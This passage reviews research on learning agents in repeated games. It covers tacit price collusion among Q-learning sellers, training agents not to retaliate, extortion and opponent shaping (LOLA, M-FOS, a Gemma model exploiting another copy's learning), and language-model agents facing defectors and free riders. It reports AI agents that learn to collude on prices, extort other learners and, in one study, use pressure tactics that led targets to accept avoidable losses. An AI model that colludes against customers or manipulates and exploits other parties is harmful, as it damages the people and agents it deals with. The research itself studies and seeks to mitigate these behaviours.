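A single resting point explains why prices recovered, but not why they fell first. The starting values may partly explain the fall. Before training, each seller's table gives the highest value to a price of about 1.58 in every situation, because this is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that sellers rarely visit most situations once they experiment less, so many entries keep their starting values or rest on a few samples. A disturbance could therefore move a seller into a rarely visited situation where its price is low by default. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rival's price fell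 below 1.58 after a forced cut, to about 1.47 on average.

To see whether the agents tracked their opponents, the researchers paired each of the 2,048 agents with nine scripted ones. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents had averaged 0.67 with their training partners but averaged only 0.16 against the scripted opponents. They did little better against one that always charged the monopoly price (0.22) than against one that always charged the competitive price (0.12).

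One of the scripted opponents played grim trigger. Both sides started at a cooperative price, so the opponent would have kept its price high as long as the agent did. Yet 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut it within four periods, which set off a permanent price war. The agents had evidently not learned a general rule for handling opponents that punish. But this test measures whether a threat restrains the agents, not whether they would retaliate themselves.

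A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. It raised profit by 0.035 at first and lowered it by 0.208 later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable series of price changes against each partner's frozen strategy. This raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. In five further pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%.

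The price war therefore deters a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Deterring every such series is a demanding standard, because the calculation assumes that the deviator knows its partner's whole strategy and that the partner never learns. An agent may also retaliate without deterring every attack, so the profitable plans are better evidence against full deterrence than against retaliation. Price rises provoked the same response as price cuts, which is stronger evidence against retaliation.

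The agents did not learn to punish selectively, even though their simple design allowed it. The researchers wrote two punishing strategies by hand that fitted into the same kind of table the agents used. One punished a rival only while it kept undercutting, and the other punished it forever.

### A convention between two sellers

Each agent's learned behavior was specific to its partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers conclude that high prices were a convention of the pair, not a strategy that either agent could use with other partners. The convention lasted because the agents had stopped experimenting and never tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

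Calvano and colleagues also found that new partners cooperated poorly at first, and the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. But their agents kept learning, and the gain rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, though at a somewhat lower profit. Changing partners may therefore break up a high-price convention only temporarily.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested whether prices could rise even when retaliation was impossible. The agents again used Q-tables to set prices. Some kept the same partner throughout training, while others changed partners repeatedly. In half of the conditions, agents could not see their rival's prices, so they could not respond to a price cut. Even in these conditions, agents with permanent partners earned on average 53% of the extra profit available from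 monopoly prices, compared with 23% for agents whose partners changed.

One possible explanation is that two permanent partners learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at its current price, so their profit estimates can rise together. Banchio and Mantegazza named this process *spontaneous coupling*. Arslan and colleagues tested predictions based on it, and only about half held.

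In the conditions where agents could see each other's prices, the researchers measured how much of a price war is ordinary competition. They continued each market twice from the same point, once with a forced price cut and once without, and took the difference in the rival's prices between the two runs as its response. They then subtracted the response of an imaginary seller that always chose the most profitable price for the current period.

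The subtraction matters because one seller's price cut lowers the other's most profitable price, even if the other isn't punishing anyone. Under the market's demand formula, if one seller cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60, the other's most profitable price for that period falls from about 1.60 to 1.53. Arslan and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment where the rival could see the cut. After subtracting it, they could not establish whether agents with permanent partners punished more than the others. The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they considered important, so this result doesn't rule out learned punishment.

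### Punishment between traders

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) found better evidence of learned punishment in a different market. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both, so each agent could gain by selling before the other, but both got worse prices if both rushed to sell. The agents learned by a policy gradient method, using networks that took the history of prices and their own trades as input. They couldn't see each other's trades, although a large sale noticeably lowered the price.

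All ten trained pairs sold more slowly at first than competitive traders would, which lowered both agents' costs. To find a tempting deviation, the researchers trained new agents against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule, and the new agents learned to beat it. The researchers then went back to the original pairs, forced one agent to make the first trade of the new schedule, and let it follow its own policy again afterward. The other agent responded by selling more than usual in steps 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

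The researchers compared the deviator's total cost in three cases:

- *C*₁: nobody forces a deviation.
- *C*₂: the agent deviates, and the other keeps to its usual schedule.
- *C*₃: the agent deviates, and the other responds as it has learned to.

The gain from deviating without punishment is *C*₁ − *C*₂, and the loss caused by the response is *C*₃ − *C*₂. The loss exceeded the gain in all 10,000 comparisons, which came from 500 test episodes for each agent in each pair. The market had almost no random price movement, so the episodes were nearly identical and the evidence effectively comes from ten pairs. The method still isolates the harm done by the response, because the forced trade is the same whether or not the other agent responds.

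The response also seems to have been more than an ordinary competitive adjustment. It left the punisher's own cost almost unchanged on average, but the researchers found other schedules that would have earned the punisher more and hurt the deviator less. An agent that chose its most profitable reply would have used one of those. However, the punisher may have missed them because it had not fully learned its best reply.

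During training, trades resembling the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that punishment deterred these trades. But they were also reducing the agents' random experimentation over much of this period, which would have made unusual trades rarer anyway.

In both Koulouris and Campajola's study of traders and the audit of sellers, the response usually made a single forced deviation unprofitable. The audit also tested whether harmless changes provoke the same response, whether the response works on strangers, and whether a better-planned deviation would be profitable. Koulouris and Campajola tested one deviation between permanent partners, so their results don't answer these questions. Their agents also had more memory than the sellers and a different learning rule, either of which might help an agent learn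 to retaliate.

### Training agents not to retaliate

If retaliation keeps prices high, discouraging it during training should bring them down. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, developed a method for this called CURB. It changes the reward that each agent learns from:

training reward = profit − λ × (difference between the agent's behaviour after a rival defects and after it cooperates)

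The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. CURB measures the difference in behavior by comparing how often the agent chooses each price after a defection and after cooperation, adding up the gaps and halving the total. The result is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both situations and 1 if its choices never overlap. Suppose an agent charges a low price 70% of the time after a defection and 20% of the time after cooperation, and otherwise charges a high price. The difference is 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the agent loses 0.1 a period, or a tenth of its monopoly profit. In the pricing experiments, a price counted as a defection if it was below the median of recent prices.

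With the penalty alone, both agents could charge high prices regardless of what the other did. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. The agents received five of these every 100 steps.

In the two-seller market, the full method with λ at 0.2 cut the agents' share of the extra monopoly profit from 88% to 0.3%. The penalty alone reduced it only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. Agents trained with a stronger penalty of 0.5 and no invented experiences no longer responded when the researchers forced a rival to cut its price. The full method also worked with three sellers and in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, though in both cases it took the stronger penalty to bring the extra profit close to zero.

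Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a penalty λ rules out stable outcomes that depend on punishment if λ exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. In this market that gap is more than 0.7 of the monopoly profit, so the proof does not cover the penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 that the researchers used.

CURB's success is weak evidence that retaliation had kept prices high. Its designers assumed that Calvano and colleagues' interpretation was correct, and the invented experiences directly encourage undercutting. The penalty also applies to any change in behaviour after a price cut, including an ordinary competitive reply.

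The penalty suits markets, where customers benefit if sellers cannot punish undercutting. Among exploiters, it would remove a useful defence. Tit for tat would receive the largest possible penalty, because its responses to defection and cooperation never overlap.

### A procedure for identifying retaliation

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for any game in which researchers can save trained agents and run them again:

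1. Stop the learning and wait until the agents' behaviour settles. Continue from that point twice, once undisturbed and once with one agent forced to defect. The difference in the other agent's behaviour is its response.
2. Force changes that help the other agent as well as changes that harm it. If both provoke the same response, the agent is reacting to disturbance in general.
3. Calculate the most profitable immediate reply to the defection, and subtract it from the response.
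4. Repeat the defection while holding the other agent to its usual behaviour. This shows how much the response costs the defector. Then look for the most profitable series of defections, since a response that makes one attack unprofitable may not deter others.
5. Pair the agents with strangers and with scripted opponents, including one that punishes and one that never reacts.
6. Run the same tests on random policies and on a retaliator written by hand, to check that the tests can tell them apart.
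7. Train new agents that cannot observe what their co-players do. If they reach the same outcome, it does not depend on retaliation.

An agent may pass only some of these tests. If it responds mainly to harm but an opponent could still gain from a planned series of defections, it retaliates without fully deterring attacks. If it responds only to its training partner, its retaliation may be real but offers little protection against a new attacker.

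## Learners that exploit other learners, and how to resist them

The planned price changes beat pricing algorithms that had stopped learning. An attacker has another way to exploit an opponent that is still learning, because the opponent learns partly from the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker rewards cooperation slightly more than defection, an opponent that only tries to improve its own payoff will learn to cooperate, even when the attacker keeps most of the gains.

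### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Extortion* is a strategy under which the other player does best by cooperating, but the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can do this. The extortioner, X, forces the two players' long-run average scores into the relation

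s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X gains three points above P for every point that Y gains above it, whatever Y does.

X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. For χ = 3 and the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each probability is a starting value plus 1/26 of the outcome's departure from the relation. The starting value is 1 if X cooperated in that round and 0 if X defected, and the departure is (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1).

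| Previous round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | Departure | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

This works because, in a long game, X switches from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the expected changes in X's behaviour average zero. These changes are the departures divided by 26, so the departures also average zero and the relation holds. (Any divisor of 13 or more keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.) Press and Dyson derived the result by making a determinant equal zero, so they called the wider family *zero-determinant strategies*. Tit for tat belongs to it, as the fair case in which χ is 1. Other members let X fix Y's score at any value between 1 and 3, but no strategy lets X fix its own score.

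The next table shows what happens if Y cooperates at random in a certain share of rounds.

| Share of rounds in which Y cooperates | Y's average score | X's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Y earns more with each step toward cooperation, so an agent that tries small changes and keeps the profitable ones ends up cooperating all the time. X then cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortion factor of 5, and it ended in full cooperation in every run, though they did not prove that this must always happen. The learner then earned 1.59 points a round and the extortioner 3.94. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives Y no advantage over X.

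Very high demands bring X little extra. As χ increases, X's best score approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, which Y could get by defecting.

### Programs that learn to shape a learner

Press and Dyson worked out extortion mathematically. Programs can also discover it through opponent shaping, which Yang and colleagues used to train agents that reward each other.

The first well-known method was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and R₁ the first agent's reward. A naive learner changes φ₁ in the direction that most increases R₁(φ₁, φ₂), as if φ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead increases

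R₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂)

where Δφ₂ is the step that the opponent is about to take to improve its own reward. This step depends on φ₁. If the first agent always defects, the opponent's next step is towards defection, but if it returns cooperation, the step may be towards cooperation. LOLA takes this difference into account.

LOLA needs the opponent's policy, rewards and learning rule to calculate the step. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet, and it looks only a few steps ahead.

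*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that does not model the opponent's learning rule. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode. The opponent learns between episodes, and M-FOS learns by trial and error how its choices affect the opponent, aiming to maximise its total reward over 100 episodes. In the simplest games, however, M-FOS still had access to the opponent's current policy, and it trained against opponents that started learning afresh each time.

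Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to see the other agent's policy. Their agent uses one network that reads the history of many episodes and infers from it how the other agent is learning. The method also corrects a credit assignment problem. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel before it updates its policy. In a batch of 100, an action in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the update, but the update changes the learner's behaviour in all 100 games. The method therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. When trained without this correction, the same network failed to shape naive learners properly. The method still assumes that the other agent's learning rule stays the same.

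### What shaping costs the learner

Lu and colleagues pitted these methods against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player lost 1 point if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
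| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did better against LOLA than it would have against another naive learner. Against M-FOS, it did worse than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. Press and Dyson's extortion cannot push an opponent that low. M-FOS did this by playing tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternating between extortion and outright defection faster than the learner could adjust.

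The researchers then gave M-FOS an opponent that could see its next policy and play the best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the two agents' scores fell close to the line that defines extortion. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers had not expected M-FOS to rediscover a strategy that theorists had found only a decade earlier. The victory over LOLA is less secure because it appeared with only one of the two training algorithms. The other produced a draw at about −1.

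Shaping doesn't always harm the learner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, a simpler version of M-FOS, and tested it in longer games. In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.63 an episode and the naive learner lost 3.35. But in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.44 and the naive learner 21.49, whereas two naive learners playing each other earned only 5.56 each. A version of M-FOS earned less in that game than the learner it was shaping, 15.49 to 23.88.

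Meulemans and colleagues found something similar in a two-player version of Cleanup, a game where someone must clean a river before apples will grow. Their agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to fire their beams less often. The partners did more than their share of the work, yet earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. Whether shaping has hurt a learner therefore depends on what it would have earned otherwise, and a falling share of the gains is not enough to show harm.

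### When two shapers meet

If two extortioners with a factor of 3 play each other and neither changes its strategy, each earns 1 point a round. Each strategy requires its player's gain above 1 point to be three times the other's, and both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero.

If both are still learning, however, each is in the same position as Y above and can earn more by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners until the agents became extortioners. When these agents then played each other, their strategies became cooperative.

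Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. A shaper has to detect how its behaviour changes what another agent learns, and this effect is clearest in a naive learner that updates its policy between episodes. In a mixed group, games against naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and games against other shapers moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Lu and colleagues similarly started M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with copies of M-FOS. The copies mostly ended up playing tit for tat with each other.

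LOLA doesn't need naive learners in the group because it simulates one, starting from the other agent's actual policy and computing where a few naive learning steps would take it. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, because the simulated opponent still resembled another shaper. When they looked many steps ahead, the simulated opponent became a naive learner, and the two agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

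Learners that exploit other learners can do very badly against each other in Chicken. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and each driver loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA learned to go straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve, which earned it an average of 0.94 points against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96.

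A later method, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two agents amounts to:

value of an action = own advantage + βγ × (own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

An *advantage* is how much better an action turns out than the agent expected. β sets the strength of the shaping, γ is the discount factor, and older advantages count for less. The second term favours actions that hurt the other agent if recent play has gone badly for the learner, and actions that help the other agent if it has gone well. The learner therefore learns to retaliate and to reward without modelling the other's learning rule. The method also works with more than two agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapted the method to language models,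 aiming to train them to cooperate without becoming exploitable.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool

These methods treat naive learners and shapers as different agents, but Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can be both. It can adapt quickly within a game by using the game's history, as a naive learner adapts between games. It learns to shape others through slower changes to its weights.

The agents trained against a pool of other learners and fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player scored 1 point when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. When only one cooperated, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The agents were not told whom they were facing.

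The researchers used two learning algorithms. One was a standard policy gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game, and chose moves by simulating the next 15 rounds with it. With both algorithms, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, until it could find the best reply to each within a single game.
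2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It cooperated enough to make cooperation the frozen agent's best reply, and took the larger share.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.

Partway through training in the mixed pool, agents began each game by trying to extort their opponent. If the opponent was another learner, cooperation increased as the game went on. The agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not respond like tit for tat.

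This account also explains why agents ended in mutual defection when they trained without the fixed strategies or received a description of each opponent. In both cases they didn't need to work out whom they were facing, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible.

The last stage was less reliable with the policy gradient method. Its extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. They had also exploited the frozen agent more harshly in the second stage, averaging about 1.25 points a round, compared with about 0.9 for agents that used the prediction method.

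The study is good evidence that a varied training pool can lead selfish agents to cooperate, but weaker evidence that those agents are safe among exploiters. The agent exploited in the second stage had learned only from fixed strategies, and the researchers did not train a new exploiter against the cooperative agents from the mixed pool. Those cooperative agents still adapt within a game, so a patient exploiter might be able to exploit them too.

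### Language models as shapers and victims

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and made each move by producing a single word or letter. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all five.

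| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent again earned less than the 1 point a round that constant defection would have guaranteed. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, then held it steady for a while so that the opponent would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it again until it was taking almost everything. The extra information in the shaper's prompt did not explain this, since an ordinary learner given a summary of the episode so far did not achieve the same effect.

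Opponents that were more cooperative at the start ended with slightly lower scores. The researchers varied the opponent's initial chance of cooperating by changing the words that stood for the moves. Opponents that started at about 75% ended with 0.01 points a round, those at 50% with 0.04 and those at 25% with 0.07. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The difference was clearer in Chicken, where opponents that were initially more willing to swerve ended with 1.00 and the least willing with 1.05. The shapers also withdrew cooperation faster from opponents that were more cooperative at the start. An initial tendency to defect therefore delayed exploitation but did little to prevent it.

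Whether shaping harmed the opponent depended on what the shaper was trying to maximise. In the stag hunt, where both players gain most by hunting together, the same method helped both. Without a shaper, nine runs in ten settled on hunting alone, which is safer but earns less reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the researchers changed the shaper's reward so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation, its opponent's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

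The experiment used one small model in two-player games, and the victim kept updating its weights on data from its exploiter. A deployed model with frozen weights can't be shaped this way, although it may still adapt within a conversation. The models also couldn't talk to each other. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an opponent optimised for profit did send messages, relying mainly on ordinary negotiating tactics such as claims of urgency and plausible-sounding constraints. Some of its targets accepted outright losses that they could easily have avoided.

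### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner's strategy was fixed and the victim learned. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, considered the reverse, in which the victim's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adjusts its demands to earn more. They looked for *unbending* strategies, which meet two conditions against any extortioner:

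- The extortioner's score falls whenever it raises its extortion factor, or ∂s_X/∂χ < 0.
- Neither player's score depends on the extortioner's other free choice, which is the divisor in the calculation above.

Against such a strategy, an extortioner can earn more only by reducing χ towards 1, where the two players earn the same.

One example is a *generous* zero-determinant strategy. With the standard payoffs, the defender can always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and cooperate 30% of the time after being exploited, 80% after exploiting the extortioner, and 20% after mutual defection. This forces the defender's score, s_Y, and the extortioner's score, s_X, into the relation 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X). The defender falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as the extortioner does, so the extortioner can reach 3 only if the defender does too.

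| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner against a full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extortioner against the unbending player | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extortioner that demands more earns more against a full cooperator but less against an unbending player. The unbending player never outscores the extortioner, and until the extortioner lowers its demands, the unbending player earns less than it would by giving in.

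Tit for tat is a borderline case. It keeps the two scores equal, so any extortioner with a factor above 1 earns exactly 1 point against it. Reducing the factor from 3 to 2 does not raise the extortioner's score, so one that learns in small steps gets no sign that a fairer offer would help. Against the generous strategy, each small concession raises the extortioner's score. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only if T + S is less than 2P, meaning that the players' total is lower when one exploits the other than when both defect. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition. In games that do, win-stay, lose-shift even outscores the extortioner.

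Unbending strategies can also steer learners that did not begin as extortioners. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, studied a learner that responds only to its partner's last move. Some unbending strategies led the learner to full cooperation from any starting point, but with others the outcome depended on the starting point. In one example, cooperating took 1 from a player's payoff and added 4 to the other player's, and the learner never cooperated after its partner defected. Against one unbending strategy, it came to cooperate if it initially answered cooperation with cooperation more than one time in seven. Below that, it learned to always defect, which would earn it 2.22 a round while the unbending player lost 0.56.

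Like generous tit for tat, the generous zero-determinant strategy does poorly against constant defectors. It earns 0.78 points a round against them, while defecting back would earn 1.

Population size also matters. Chen and Fu compared an extortioner with an extortion factor of 2 to an unbending strategy called the PSO Gambler, which other researchers had found by computer search. When the two meet, the Gambler earns 1.5 and the extortioner earns 2. But two Gamblers earn 3 each when they meet, while two extortioners earn 1 each. Natural selection can therefore favour the Gambler in populations of three or more, but the extortioner always has the advantage in a population of two.

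### Whether to adapt

An agent facing an extortioner with a factor of 3 can adapt and earn 1.91 a round, or resist with the generous strategy and earn 1.40. If the extortioner never changes, resisting loses about half a point a round with no later gain. If the extortioner is also learning and eventually makes a fair offer, the resister earns 3 a round from then on. If that change is sudden, resisting earns more in total than adapting as long as the change comes within roughly the first two thirds of the relationship.

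The agent usually can't tell in advance which kind of extortioner it has met. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the proposer will notice and might make a better offer. Both the extortioner and its victim therefore gain by appearing unable to change. If both commit to not changing, each waits for the other to learn, like the two LOLA agents in Chicken.

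Chen and Fu also modelled pairs in which both players adapt, but at different speeds. The unbending player could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as it stayed partly unbending. This suggests that an agent can adapt without adapting fully. It could, for example, learn freely but return to defection whenever its average score fell below what constant defection guarantees. This rule would have limited the losses of the naive learners that M-FOS and the Gemma shaper exploited. It would not stop ordinary extortion, which always leaves the victim slightly better off than mutual defection.

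People resist extortion even when doing so lowers their own payoffs. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate program outscored every person it played but earned less than the generous program, because people refused to cooperate fully with it. Their refusal reduced the extortioner's earnings even more than their own. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* likewise argues that selfish learning cannot fully explain how people adapt in such games.

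This resistance has limits. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), extortion arose readily when some players had more strategic power than others. It also withstood attempts at discipline in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, where players earned a bonus for being more competitive. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played long games against what they knew were computer programs. Once they had learned how the programs played, they cooperated with extortionate ones about as often as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid.

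## Language-model agents among hostile players

The people who refused to give in to extortionate programs in the laboratory already had ideas of fairness before they played. A language model also starts with habits from its training. If a model with frozen weights attacks or retaliates, it may be adapting in context to the players around it, or it may have a fixed *disposition*, a way of playing that it would use against anyone.

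### Same model, different opponents

A model that always cooperates and a model that plays tit for tat both cooperate in every round against their own copies, so games between copies cannot distinguish them. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator would cooperate ten times and the tit-for-tat player once. A useful experiment therefore keeps the model and prompt the same and changes only the opponents. The opponents should follow fixed scripts, since a live opponent also reacts to the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave every model the same 13 scripted opponents, including a constant defector, tit for tat and a "gradual" player that punishes with increasingly long runs of defection. Experiments should also reword the prompt while keeping the opponents the same, because a change of wording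 may affect behaviour as much as a hostile opponent does.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again, and rewording the prompt did not change this. It is unclear whether GPT-4 was retaliating or maximizing its score, because this opponent cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, which made continued defection the most profitable reply. An opponent that defected once and then played tit for tat would have been a harder test, because a grudge would then have lowered GPT-4's score.

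Later experiments used more varied opponents. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) varied how often the opponent cooperated and found that three older models cooperated more than people usually do. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as tit for tat and responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy, though they adapted less well than people. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran tournaments with classic strategies in 2025. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in those tournaments showed distinct strategic "fingerprints", meaning that they differed from one another in how they played.

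### After a betrayal

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) scripted the betrayal by telling two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received none and its victim received 10. A second experiment let an apologising player take over some of the other's penalty. For example, a lone defector could take over 5 of its victim's 10, leaving each with 5. The researchers tested four models and repeated every condition ten times, for a total of 8,640 games.

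The models reacted differently to the same events. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro offered compensation after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did. Claude apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral apologised after being exploited and then kept defecting, even when its opponent cooperated. An agent that forgives whenever it receives an apology would do badly against a partner like Mistral.

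Since every model received the same prompts, these differences must come largely from the models. The experiment is weaker evidence of how a model treats a hostile stranger. Both players were copies of one model, so either could have caused a failed reconciliation. The betrayal was also only a line in the prompt, and the game ended after the next choice, so players faced no later consequences.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed reactions over more rounds. Copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource or chose how much to produce for a market. From the agents' moves and written reasoning, the researchers fitted a rule for the weight θ that an agent gives to the others' payoffs. When agents can see one another's actions, it is

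θ = (share of rounds remaining) × exp(−λE)

Here E is how far the opponent has exceeded the cooperative level, and λ sets how sharply the agent reacts. With half the rounds left and no deviation, θ is 0.5. In the tests, θ fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent deviated. A separate weight on matching the opponent's action rose with each deviation and fell when the opponent corrected itself. Agents dropped this weight in the last round because punishing could no longer bring any benefit.

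This is close to a deterrent in the game-theoretic sense. But in the bidding game, the prompt included an explanation of why low bids benefit everyone and an instruction to bid high in the next round to punish an opponent that exploited the agent. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit played the best immediate reply. The agents knew how to retaliate, but the experiment is weak evidence that they would have chosen to without the instruction.

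### Partners that never contribute

Huynh and colleagues tested adaptation more strictly. Six players held 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining savings with a probability that varied between games. In some games, a model played with five scripted partners that never contributed. The model could give at most 40 units, too few to reach the target, so its best reply was to give nothing.

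None of the five models did that. The table shows the units contributed per game. In games with free riders, the target was out of reach after six or seven rounds, even if everybody contributed the maximum from then on. The last column shows how much the model contributed after that point.

| Model | Beside copies of itself | Beside free riders, while the target was still possible | Beside free riders, afterwards |
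|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The models did not know that their partners followed scripts, so some early contributions may have been reasonable attempts to start cooperation, but no belief about the partners can justify the later ones. Qwen gave more to groups of free riders than to copies of itself, which makes it especially easy to exploit.

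The study's title is slightly overstated, because partners did affect what the models contributed. When partners always gave the same amount, the kind of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The risk of disaster explained hardly any, although it would explain half the variation if a model always chose the best reply. The models responded to their partners, but not profitably.

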